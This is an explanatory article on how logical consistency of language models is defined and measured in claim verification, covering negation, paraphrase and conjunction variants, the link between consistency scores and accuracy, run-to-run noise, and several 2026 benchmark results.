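# Logical consistency of language models across variants of a claim, and whether consistency training makes them more reliable

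## What does it mean for a model to be logically consistent about a claim?

People use language models to check whether evidence supports a claim. A model is logically consistent about a claim when its answers to related forms of that claim do not contradict each other. If it accepts that a shop opens at nine, it should also accept that nine is the shop's opening time and reject the claim that the shop does not open at nine. Models that answer most questions correctly can still be inconsistent, and researchers have tried to train them to be more consistent.

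The checking task is called claim verification, or fact verification. Its usual form comes from *FEVER* (2018), by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, a collection of 185,445 short claims. Annotators wrote the claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. In a separate step, they compared each claim with Wikipedia's text and labeled it "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

In that project, the evidence sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" supports the claim "Shakira is a singer" and refutes the claim "Shakira is not a singer". Thorne and colleagues advised labelling the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information", although many readers would call it refuted. A person can hold two citizenships, and they wanted the label to record only what the evidence establishes, not what annotators know about the world. Only something more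 explicit, such as a statement that Canada had denied her citizenship, would justify "refuted".

### The label each variant requires

A claim variant is a statement derived from a claim so that the variant's correct label follows from the claim's label. The variant's label is easiest to derive when the three labels are read strictly. "Supported" means the claim must be true if the evidence is true, "refuted" means the claim must be false if the evidence is true, and "not enough information" means neither holds.

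A paraphrase is true under the same conditions as the original claim, so it must have the same label. Negation swaps the labels for true and false, because evidence that shows a claim is false also shows that its negation is true. "Not enough information" stays the same under negation, because a sentence that doesn't establish whether Shakira is Canadian also doesn't establish whether she is not. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) applies the same rule to its test questions, where negation swaps "Yes" and "No" but leaves "Cannot be determined" unchanged.

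Negating a claim swaps its label, so negating it twice restores the original. One of Gu and Chen's question families puts several phrases such as "it is not the case that" in front of "cats are mammals". The correct answer is "Yes" with two of these phrases and "No" with three.

Conjunctions, which join two claims with "and", are more complicated. The evidence supports a conjunction only if it supports both parts, and refutes the conjunction if it refutes either part. If one part is supported and the other is undecided, the conjunction is undecided. But when both parts are undecided, the conjunction can still be refuted. The evidence settles neither "Shakira is Canadian" nor "Shakira is not Canadian", but any evidence refutes their conjunction because the two claims contradict each other. Anyone who writes test items by joining undecided claims has to check for this. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues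 (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, use yes/no answers, so this problem does not arise, because a conjunction deserves a "yes" exactly when both parts do.

*Prompt to be Consistent is Better than Self-Consistent?* (Zeng and Gao, 2023) also uses a variant that puts "It is unclear that" before the claim. This variant is a statement about the evidence, so it is always either true or false. It is false if the evidence confirms or refutes the claim, and true otherwise.

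| Label of the original claim | Paraphrase or double negation | Negation | "It is unclear that …" | Joined by "and" to a supported claim | Joined by "and" to a refuted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Supported | Refuted | Refuted | Supported | Refuted |
| Refuted | Refuted | Supported | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Not enough information | Not enough information | Not enough information | Supported | Not enough information | Refuted |

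So two answers can have different labels and be logically consistent, or have the same label and contradict each other. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), repeats an example in which LLaMa-2 70b answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?" Some contradictions appear only when three answers are compared. Macaw, another model in the survey, answered that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, but also that a magpie does not have wings.

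Not every rewording yields a variant in this sense. FEVER's annotators also altered claims by making them more general or by replacing one name with another. Evidence that supports "Shakira is a Colombian singer" also supports the more general "Shakira is a singer", but evidence that refutes the first claim may support the second, refute it or leave it undecided. A claim can also be negated incorrectly. The negation of "Every bird can fly" is "Not every bird can fly". "No bird can fly" is a much stronger claim, and both it and the original are false. A test that treated it as the negation would therefore mark a model that correctly rejected both claims as contradicting itself.

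The strict reading also sets a higher standard than annotators use in practice. Under the FEVER guideline, annotators judged whether the selected sentences gave "strong reason" to believe a claim true, or "stronger reason" to believe it false. Paraphrases should still receive the same label under this looser standard. Negation reliably swaps the supported and refuted labels only if annotators require equally strong evidence for both, but the guideline's wording, read literally, sets different standards. Conjunctions are affected most. If two independent claims are each 90 per cent likely, their conjunction is only 81 per cent likely, so an annotator could reasonably label each claim supported but hesitate over the conjunction.

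### Consistent and wrong

A model's answers can be consistent with each other or not, and correct or not, which gives four cases. Given the Shakira sentence as evidence, a model could respond to "Shakira is a singer" and its negation as follows.

| Answer to the claim | Answer to its negation | Do the answers fit together? | Is the answer to the claim correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Refuted | Yes | Yes |
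| Supported | Supported | No | Yes |
| Refuted | Refuted | No | No |
| Refuted | Supported | Yes | No |

If all the answers in a group are correct, they are consistent with one another. An inconsistent group therefore contains at least one mistake. This makes consistency an attractive check, because anyone can use it to detect that there is a mistake without knowing the right labels. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as they are in the last row.

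A model can pass many consistency tests and still be wrong, because the rules for variants constrain how answers relate to one another and hardly constrain how they relate to the evidence. Suppose a model swapped "supported" and "refuted" on every claim. It would get every claim with a firm label wrong, yet pass every paraphrase and negation test. It would fail on conjunctions, because one refuted part is enough to make a conjunction refuted, while one supported part is not enough to make it supported. A model that answered "not enough information" to everything would do even better on these tests, since it could pass paraphrases, negations and many conjunctions. In the table of required labels, it would fail only the "It is unclear that" variant and the conjunction with a firmly refuted claim.

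Consistent wrong answers are common. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, reworded each question in up to ten ways, and sorted 23,170 observations into the four cases. They counted answers as consistent if the score was at least 0.8, where 1 means all the answers are identical.

- Consistent and correct: 84.5 per cent
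- Inconsistent but correct on the original question: 6.8 per cent
- Inconsistent and wrong: 3.5 per cent
- Consistent and wrong: 5.2 per cent

Consistently wrong answers were rare overall, but they made up 60 per cent of all the errors. That figure is slightly imprecise because the score counts identical answers as consistent, and one of the ten rewordings was a negation, which should have changed the answer. A model that overlooked the "not" would be scored as consistent there, even though it contradicted itself by the logic above.

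### Two things with similar names

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used "self-consistency" in a different sense in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model work through the same question many times, with some randomness in each attempt, and took the most frequent final answer. They reasoned that correct lines of thought tend to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. With 40 attempts per question, PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent without further training.

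Logical consistency concerns how a model's answers change when the question changes, which that procedure doesn't test because it repeats the same question. A model could answer "supported" in 40 out of 40 attempts for a claim and in 40 out of 40 for its negation, so both votes would be unanimous even though the answers contradict each other. Cheng and colleagues note that some researchers also use "self-consistency" to mean the absence of contradictions, and Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, found that definitions across the field sometimes conflict. Novikova and colleagues usefully distinguish testing a model on several equivalent inputs from sampling several outputs for one input. They also warn that repeated sampling with high randomness can make a model look less consistent than it is, because it makes the model produce words it would normally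 avoid.

Variation between runs of the same prompt is a separate problem. Most systems have a "temperature" setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word). Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest score. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at that setting gave different outputs about a quarter of the time for gpt-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time for llama3.1-8b. Those figures come from comparing whole texts, and two differently worded texts may well contain the same verdict.

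The cause is that computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. A server usually processes several users' requests in one batch, and a change in the batch's size or shape can change that order, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work by Thinking Machines Lab. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model running alone with the same model in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and in all 62 cases the top two candidates had almost equal scores. Nothing changed between two runs of the model alone.

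A model that is nearly undecided may therefore give different verdicts on a claim and its paraphrase because of noise rather than the wording. Repeating the claim unchanged shows how much of the disagreement comes from noise. Removing the noise would not have helped in the albatross example, because a model that answers each prompt the same way every time can still contradict itself across prompts.

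### From probing models to training them

Interest in the question grew out of attempts to find out what facts language models had stored. In the late 2010s, researchers gave models such as BERT sentences with a blank and treated the model's top prediction as a stored fact. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added "not" to these sentences. BERT completed both "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" with "fly". Across most of their data, the models ranked the possible fillers in nearly the same order for a sentence and its negation.

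They then asked whether a model could learn negation. They trained BERT from scratch on an artificial world of 200 subjects and 20 adjectives, with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It filled in about 90 per cent of blanks correctly in sentences it had seen, but only about 20 per cent in new ones. They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task, in this case sentences labelled true or false. After that, it classified every new sentence correctly. The comparison is not quite even, because judging a sentence is a different task from filling in a blank, and the artificial sentences all followed one pattern. Still, the result suggested that labelled examples could teach a model the negation it had not learned from ordinary text.

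Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) next tested consistency across paraphrases in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "X originally aired on Y" and "X premiered on Y", and checked whether a model filled the blank the same way in both patterns of a pair. BERT-large did so for 61 per cent of the pairs, even though it had to choose from a short list of candidates. Their definition of consistency deliberately excluded correctness, so a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100 per cent consistent but 23 per cent accurate. BERT-large also gave the same wrong answer under three different phrasings when it named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger.

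Elazar and colleagues also tried consistency training, which is any fine-tuning that pushes a model towards compatible answers on related inputs. They continued training BERT-base with a penalty that grew as its predictions for two paraphrases diverged. Training on only three relations raised consistency on 25 others from 58.2 to 64.0 per cent, and accuracy from 45.6 to 47.4 per cent. When they dropped the ordinary word-prediction training that ran alongside the penalty, consistency rose to 80.8 per cent but accuracy fell to 16.9 per cent, an early sign that consistency training can make a model less accurate.

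Later work on claim verification mostly uses larger models. Adjusting all of a large model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, takes a lot of computation and can be unstable when there are few examples. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Zeng and Gao use a version in which the added parameters are lists of numbers that scale signals inside the network up or down.

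The examples also need labels. A gold label is one that people have chosen or checked. Where there are no gold labels, researchers can use pseudo-labels, which come from a model's own predictions. This takes little work for variants, because the model labels only the original claim and logical rules determine the labels of its variants. But if the model wrongly answers "supported" to "Shakira is Canadian", the rules assign "supported" to every paraphrase and "refuted" to the negation. Training on those labels teaches the model to repeat its mistake consistently.

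## How is consistency measured, and how much of the score is only accuracy?

A consistency score is the share of groups of related claims on which a model's answers fit together. Novikova and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to compute one. Scores with similar names can measure different things. Some require correct labels, while others only compare a model's answers with each other. A model's accuracy also limits how high or low its consistency can be, so part of a consistency score may add no information beyond accuracy.

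The table gives the main scores for yes/no answers, where f(x) is the model's answer to x, and p and q are claims. Each score is the fraction of groups in the test that meet the condition.

| Score | Condition a group must meet | Needs correct labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | f(paraphrase of p) = f(p) | No |
| Negation consistency | f(not p) = the opposite of f(p) | No |
| "And" rule | f(p and q) = "yes" exactly when f(p) and f(q) are both "yes" | No |
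| "Or" rule | f(p or q) = "yes" exactly when at least one of f(p) and f(q) is "yes" | No |
| Family consistency | f(x) = the correct label, for the claim and for every variant | Yes |

Many papers report a flip rate instead of agreement. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changes, so for paraphrases it equals one minus the pairwise agreement.

The rules for "not", "and" and "or" come from Ghosh and colleagues. Testing the "and" rule takes three prompts, one for each part and one for the combination. In one of their examples, Llama2-7B accepted the statement that Brazil takes part in artistic gymnastics and that the sport featured at the 2012 Summer Olympics, but rejected the first part when asked about each separately. Both parts are true, so the model broke the rule even though it answered the combined statement correctly. Longer statements such as "p or (q and r)" need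 no new rule, because the scorer can work out the required answer from the model's answers to p, q and r. If "undecided" is allowed as a third label, a conjunction of two undecided parts can be undecided or refuted, so the scorer has to accept both answers unless someone has checked how the parts are related.

Paraphrase scores also depend on how agreement is calculated when a claim has more than two wordings. Suppose a model answers "supported" to four wordings of a claim and "refuted" to a fifth. Six of the ten possible pairs agree, so pairwise agreement is 0.6. The most common answer covers 0.8 of the wordings. A score that requires all five answers to agree is zero. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two such figures: the share of sets with at least two different labels, and the "mismatch rate", or how often the answer to the original wording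 differs from the majority answer. It also counts right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips separately. If ten answers flip each way, accuracy stays the same although twenty answers have changed. For factual questions, the paper's labels are "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so a model that names two different wrong people under two wordings counts as consistent.

### Scores for probabilities

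Some systems return a probability instead of a verdict. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to one, so the natural measure of inconsistency is the gap |P(p) + P(not p) − 1|, averaged over all pairs. A model that gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation has a gap of 0.3.

Measuring the size of the gap is more useful than checking whether there is one. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models against four such constraints, and at most 0.21 per cent of the measured pairs satisfied all four exactly. The paper therefore also measures the smallest change to the probabilities that would satisfy the constraints. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 would have to move to 0.55 and 0.45, a change of 0.15 each.

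Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found that the size and direction of the gap depended on how they obtained the model's probabilities. For each of 480 pairs of questions, they gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, a text and three possible labels for it, then asked whether a particular label applied and whether it did not. When they took the probabilities from the scores of the model's first token, the average gap was 0.293, mostly because the two probabilities added up to less than 1. When they asked the model to write out its probabilities, the average gap was 0.122, and the sums tended to be slightly more than 1.

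A statement and its negation can still get consistent verdicts when the gap is large. If a system accepts everything above 0.5, then 0.95 for the statement and 0.35 for its negation give consistent verdicts despite a gap of 0.3, while 0.52 and 0.51 give a contradiction with a gap of 0.03. Li and colleagues therefore also count the pairs in which both values fall on the same side of 0.5. With the first-token method, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs.

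Claim verification needs a further adjustment, because "the claim is not supported" covers both "refuted", where the evidence supports the negated claim, and "not enough information". The probabilities of "the claim is supported" and "the claim is not supported" should add up to one, and Li and colleagues tested pairs of this kind. The probabilities that the evidence supports the claim and that it supports the claim's negation should add up to one minus the probability of "not enough information". A model that gives 0.3 to each may be perfectly consistent if it gives the remaining 0.4 to "not enough information".

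### What accuracy already determines

For yes/no answers, we can calculate how far accuracy restricts negation consistency. Let a be the accuracy on the original claims, b the accuracy on their negations, and j the share of pairs in which both answers are right. Two answers are consistent if both are right or both are wrong, so a pair is inconsistent only if exactly one answer is wrong.

The share of pairs with both answers wrong is 1 − a − b + j. Adding the share with both right gives

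consistency = 1 − a − b + 2j.

The value of j is at most the smaller of a and b, and at least the larger of a + b − 1 and zero. Putting these limits into the formula gives a consistency between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|. With 90 per cent accuracy on both the claims and the negations, consistency can be anything from 0.8 to 1.0, depending on how many of the mistakes fall in the same pairs.

| 100 pairs, with 90 per cent accuracy on claims and on negations | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Consistency |
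|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes never fall in the same pair | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Mistakes are independent | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Mistakes always fall in the same pair | 90 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |

The most consistent model in the table also most often gets both answers in a pair wrong. This follows from the formula. If w is the share of pairs with both answers wrong, consistency equals (a + b − 1) + 2w. A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate only by getting both answers wrong in more pairs. For example, two pairs with one mistake each become one pair with no mistakes and one pair with two.

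The formula also shows how much a published consistency score adds to the accuracy reported with it. Before any fine-tuning, Ghosh and colleagues tested three models on simple facts from three knowledge graphs (databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object). Each fact was paired with a false counterpart. They report one accuracy for the true and false statements together, which is enough to calculate the lower limit on consistency because a + b is twice that accuracy. On one graph, Llama2-7B had an accuracy of 0.71, so its consistency had to be at least 0.42, and it was 0.44. Consistency was within 0.02 of the lower limit in all nine combinations of model and graph. This means the models hardly ever got both members of a pair wrong, and a reader could have calculated the consistency scores almost exactly from the accuracies.

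They also tested Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on claims from FEVER and negations that they wrote by hand. Its accuracy was 0.73, which puts the lower limit for consistency at 0.46, but its consistency was 0.95. By the formula, the model got both answers wrong in about a quarter of the pairs. The set contained 580 supported claims and 220 refuted ones, so a rule that said "yes" to every original claim and "no" to every negation, without reading the evidence, would have an accuracy of 0.725 and a consistency of 1.00. Gemma-2B's published scores are close to these, though they do not prove that it did something similar.

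With three labels, two wrong answers can be inconsistent with each other. For example, a model could call a supported claim "refuted" and call its negation "not enough information". The upper limit stays the same, and so does the lower limit as long as a + b is at least one, but researchers can no longer work out from consistency and accuracy how many pairs are entirely wrong, so they have to count them directly. *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026), which presents a tool that rewrites logic problems into equivalent ones, measures three rates: how often the two answers differ, how often the original answer is right but the new one is wrong, and how often both are wrong but agree. In its test, GPT-5.2 gave the same answer to both versions of about 73 per cent of the problems. It was right on both versions of 57 per cent, so it gave the same wrong answer twice on the other 16 per cent.

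### Family consistency is a form of accuracy

Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if the model answers the original question and all four reformulations correctly. This measures joint accuracy, the share of families answered entirely correctly. Johnson and Marasović (2023) call it contrast set consistency in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, and Faghih and colleagues call it reliable capability. Unlike agreement, joint accuracy counts a family of consistently wrong answers as a failure.

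A failed family is therefore not always a contradiction. Gu and Chen interpret 99 per cent accuracy on the original questions and 60 per cent family consistency to mean that a model contradicts itself about 40 per cent of the time. That is reasonable here because the model gets the original question wrong in only 1 per cent of families, so at most 1 per cent can be wrong throughout. If it got 70 per cent of the original questions right, up to 30 per cent of families could be wrong throughout without a contradiction.

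Family consistency can only fall as the families grow, since each new variant is another chance to make a mistake. The next table uses invented accuracies and assumes that mistakes are independent, so each family score is the product of the accuracies so far.

| Members of the family, added one at a time | Accuracy on this member | Family consistency so far |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 0.98 | 0.98 |
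| Paraphrase | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Negation | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Double negation | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Conjunction | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The model's average accuracy here is almost 95 per cent, but its family consistency is 76 per cent even though its mistakes are independent. Without the assumption of independence, consistency could range from 73 per cent, if no two mistakes fall in the same family, to 90 per cent, if all the other mistakes fall in families where the conjunction is also wrong. A fall from 98 to 76 per cent is therefore not evidence that the model has special trouble keeping its answers compatible. Some variants may also be harder, so a fair comparison sets the family score beside the accuracy on each variant as well as on the original claims.

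This score can't be compared between benchmarks with different family sizes. Agreement across a whole set has the same weakness. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) added up to five paraphrases to each question, and the number of distinct answers rose with every addition. The order of addition made almost no difference.

One solution is to test subsets of a fixed size. In *Measuring, Evaluating and Improving Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked models to compare items two at a time, for example to say which of two summaries was better. They then drew random subsets of the same size and counted how many were free of cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Size matters because a judge choosing at random is less likely to avoid a cycle in a larger subset. Three items allow eight patterns of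 answers, six of them without a cycle, so random choices pass 75 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for five items.

Johnson and Marasović try to separate joint accuracy from ordinary accuracy with a measure they call relative consistency. They consider every way a model's right answers could have been spread over the pairs of questions, and calculate the share that would be no more consistent than the model's actual result. In their example, one model gets 130 of 200 questions right and answers 45 of 100 pairs fully correctly. Random spreading would give about 42 such pairs, and the model's relative consistency is 93 per cent. A second model gets 150 questions right and 55 pairs fully correct. Both figures are higher than the first model's, but random spreading would give about 56 pairs, and its relative consistency is only 37 per cent.

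The calculation treats all questions as equally difficult, which the two authors acknowledge is unrealistic. If a model knows a lot about singers and little about chemistry, its right answers will cluster in the pairs about singers. Its relative consistency will then be high even if it doesn't understand how a claim relates to its variant. We can tell from a high value that the mistakes cluster, but not why they do.

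### Separating inconsistency from noise and chance

Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model answers "supported" to a claim in 90 per cent of runs and "refuted" in the rest, and does the same for a paraphrase. If each version is run once, the two answers will differ 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18), even though the wording has no effect. Studies can account for this by running the unchanged claim several times and reporting how often its answer flips, alongside the flip rate for the variants.

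Faghih and colleagues try to remove the noise by having the model always choose its most likely token. That helps, but outputs can vary even then, so repeated runs are still needed. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) measures the noise separately, with 50 prompts run 30 times each on four model settings, for 6,000 runs in all. Each prompt's repeats took place within one day and alternated between settings, so that a temporary problem at a provider would not affect only one setting.

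To measure noise in probabilities, Li and colleagues put every question twice to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They added the probabilities for each question and its negation, then took the absolute difference between the two rounds' sums. They divided this by the square root of two to estimate the noise in a single round, because the difference contains noise from both. The average was 0.013. Jev's average gap between a statement and its negation was 0.064, about five times as large, so noise explains only a small part of the gap.

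Repeating a prompt does not show whether the model failed to understand a negation or would have reacted to any change in the text. That requires a second baseline, such as a paraphrase. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of the questions when the researchers changed the patient's gender and to 14.1 per cent when they only paraphrased a sentence, a difference that was not statistically significant. In their main method, the paraphrase alters about as many tokens as the edit under study. They then draw 1,000 random samples of the prompts, with replacement, and count the samples in which the edit causes no more flips than the paraphrase.

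A test of negation can use the same comparison with paraphrases. If a model fails to reverse its answer for 10 per cent of negated claims, and changes its answer for 9 per cent of paraphrases that alter the wording as much, the word "not" may have little to do with the failures. Li and colleagues had no paraphrase baseline, and they concede that this matters. They did compare two wordings, "the label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z", which meant the same thing because X, Y and Z were the only options. Jev's probabilities for the two differed by 0.060 on average, close to the 0.064 they had measured for negation.

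Agreement can also arise by chance when a model favours one answer. A model that answers "yes" at random to 90 per cent of prompts will give the same answer to a claim and its paraphrase 82 per cent of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Yang and colleagues correct for this with the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes/no answers. It is 1 if the answers always match, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are always opposite. For the model that answers at random, it is 0 despite the 82 per cent agreement. A good model should score close to 1 on paraphrases and close to −1 on negations.

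A model that gives the same answer to everything can score perfectly on some consistency tests and zero on another. If it always answers "yes", it agrees across all paraphrases and satisfies the "and" and "or" rules, since combining two "yes" answers gives "yes". With yes/no labels, it fails only the negation test, where it scores zero. Ghosh and colleagues found both outcomes. Llama2-7B without any evidence had an accuracy of 0.51 and a negation consistency of 0.03, so it gave a statement and its negation the same answer in nearly every pair. Llama2-13B had a consistency of 1.00 when they compared statements of the form "not (p or q)" with the equivalent "not p and not q". Its accuracy was 0.25, because it had accepted every statement.

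The phi coefficient is undefined for a model that always gives the same answer, because its formula then divides zero by zero. The simplest safeguard is to publish how often the model gave each answer, separately for claims and for each type of variant. Combined counts can hide the problem, since a model that says "yes" to every claim and "no" to every negation looks balanced overall.

### Are the variants really variants?

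All these scores assume that each variant has the label the test gives it. If a supposed paraphrase changes the meaning, a model may answer it correctly and still be marked wrong. A few faulty variants can greatly lower a strict score. If one variant in twenty is faulty and each family has four variants, a model that makes no mistakes will pass only about 81 per cent of the families (0.95⁴).

Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write paraphrases, then discarded any that shared too many words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a second, smaller model checked that each version implied the other. Finally, people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, with 92 to 98 per cent agreement depending on the dataset. This procedure is careful, but filtering by a model's judgement tends to remove rewordings that are hard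 for models to interpret, and those are the ones most likely to cause flips. GPT-4.1-mini was also one of the 13 models tested, so it was evaluated on paraphrases it had written and screened.

Formal logic can replace part of this judgement. Zhou and colleagues store each problem both in English and as logical formulas, and rewrite the formulas. When a user adds a rewriting rule, Z3, a program that proves logical statements, checks on sample formulas that the rule preserves their meaning. Z3 checks only the formulas, though. A language model translates the rewritten formulas back into English and a second model compares the two, so the test still depends on models for the step most likely to change the meaning.

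Manual review can miss flawed questions. Gu and Chen checked their questions by hand and corrected faulty ones, but did not measure how often independent reviewers would agree. One of their passive-voice variants turns "Is the ground wet?" into "Is the ground made wet?", which a careful reader could take as a question about what caused the wetness. They also classify "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" as a contrapositive. A contrapositive turns "if P, then Q" into "if not Q, then not P", but the original question, whether it is true that cats are mammals, has no "if". The expected answer is correct, but a contrapositive score that includes such items partly measures something other than how models handle contrapositives.

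Negation causes the most serious problem of this kind. Ghosh and colleagues "negate" a fact in their knowledge graph tests by replacing its object with one that makes it false. For example, "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi" becomes "The capital of Vietnam is Sorkh Qaleh", a place in Iran. They argue that the notion of consistency does not depend on how one produces the negation. But a claim and its logical negation have opposite truth values, while these two sentences could both be false. A model that rejected both would be wrong about Hanoi without contradicting itself, since it might think the capital is a third city.

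For other relations, both sentences could be true. In one of their examples of inconsistency, Llama2-7B accepted that each of two films was honoured with the Golden Globe for best director. Only one of them was, but the award goes to a different film each year, so accepting both is a factual mistake rather than a contradiction. The researchers gave these pairs opposite labels by looking up which object was false, even though the two sentences are logically compatible. They also count a fact as false if it is missing from the evidence, whereas FEVER's annotators would label many such claims "not enough information".

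Swapping objects is a reasonable test of whether a model can tell a fact in the evidence from one that isn't there, but a poor test of negation, because the swapped sentence contains no "not". Kassner and Schütze found that BERT completed "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with the same word. A model with that weakness could still get a perfect score on this test.

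## How often do models contradict themselves, and can it be fixed without training?

The best model fails 3 per cent of the question groups in one 2026 test and more than half in another. Both tests use logical rewrites such as contrapositives, so the difference must come largely from how hard the questions are and how the researchers score the answers.

Gu and Chen built the more tightly controlled of the two, CRTBench. It contains 350 families of five questions, spread evenly over seven kinds of reasoning. In one family, the original question is whether the ground is wet, given the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining and the fact that it is raining. One variant replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The other three use a double negation, a single negation and the passive voice. Gu and Chen put all 1,750 questions to five models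 in April 2026. The table gives the percentages without extra reasoning settings. Each figure for a variant is the share of families in which the model answered both the original and that variant correctly.

| Model | Original | Contra-positive | Double negation | Negation | Passive voice | Whole family | Product of the four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 57 |
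| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 86.6 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 | 86.9 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 | 89.4 | 86 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 96.9 | 95 |

GPT-5.4-mini answered almost every original question correctly but failed about two families in five. The last column shows the share of families we would expect it to pass if its mistakes on the four variants were independent. That share is 0.724 × 0.846 × 0.946 × 0.987, or about 57 per cent, slightly below the 60.3 per cent it achieved. The product is rough because some families have a different variant in place of one of these four, and because a mistake on the original lowers all four rates and is therefore counted four times. Counting it once raises the estimate to 59 per cent. The margin of error on the measured figure is about five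 points either way.

Separate mistakes therefore account for almost all of the 39-point gap between accuracy and family consistency. GPT-5.4-mini does contradict itself, but this is because it often gets certain rewrites wrong, and these figures give no evidence of a further difficulty in keeping its answers compatible. The other models also did at least as well as the product predicts.

Stacked negations accounted for 25 of the 47 families that the larger GPT-5.4 failed, though they made up only 50 of the 350 families. A single "not" caused few failures in any of the five models. Models did worse in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), where they often repeated their original answer when a question was negated.

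Gu and Chen conclude that logical changes, not surface changes, cause the inconsistency. That fits GPT-5.4-mini, which lost 26 points more on contrapositives than on the passive voice. It fits Gemini 2.5 Flash less well, since that model found the passive voice the hardest of the four variants. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) supports the general pattern with evidence from probabilities. It compared the probabilities that Qwen, Llama and Gemma models gave to a claim and its opposite, and to a claim and its paraphrase. The mismatch was larger for opposites in all three models, with and without evidence. The word "not" was only part of the reason. Compared with an opposite phrased without a negation, an explicit negation made the mismatch larger for Qwen and Llama but smaller for Gemma.

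### Why the benchmarks disagree

Zhou and colleagues found far more disagreement with LGMT, even though a model passes by giving the same answer twice, right or wrong. Most of their 3,091 pairs come from FOLIO, a collection of short stories with a logical formula for every premise and conclusion. They told the models to reason step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, giving different answers in 20.8 per cent of pairs, and DeepSeek Reasoner did worst, at 29.4 per cent. GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek Chat and o4-mini fell in between.

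In many of these disagreements, the model's first answer was wrong. For example, o4-mini's answers differed in 22.1 per cent of pairs. It went from right to wrong in 13.2 per cent, and from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another in the other 8.9 per cent. Some disagreements may also be noise between runs, though noise is unlikely to explain most of them. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that labels changed on 21.1 to 37.5 per cent of similar problems after an equivalent rewrite, about 20 points more than when they repeated the problems unchanged.

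In LGMT, renaming the objects or properties in a problem changed the answer in 33.1 per cent of pairs, even though the logic stayed the same. Rewriting the conclusion changed it about as often, while restructuring the premises changed it in only 16.3 per cent. Renaming may have this effect because models rely partly on what they learned in training about the things named in a problem, and lose that help when the names change.

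*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, which groups 1,904 related questions into 493 sets. A model can fail by accepting a conditional but denying its contrapositive, or by accepting every step of an argument but rejecting its conclusion. The eighteen models tested include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The older GPT-4.1 did best, with 83.0 per cent accuracy on single questions and 46.7 per cent consistency on whole sets.

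Compounding probably explains much of this gap too. The sets contain 3.86 questions on average. If a set passes only when every answer is right, a model with 83 per cent accuracy and independent mistakes would pass about 49 per cent of the sets (0.83^3.86). The low score would then mostly reflect how hard the questions are.

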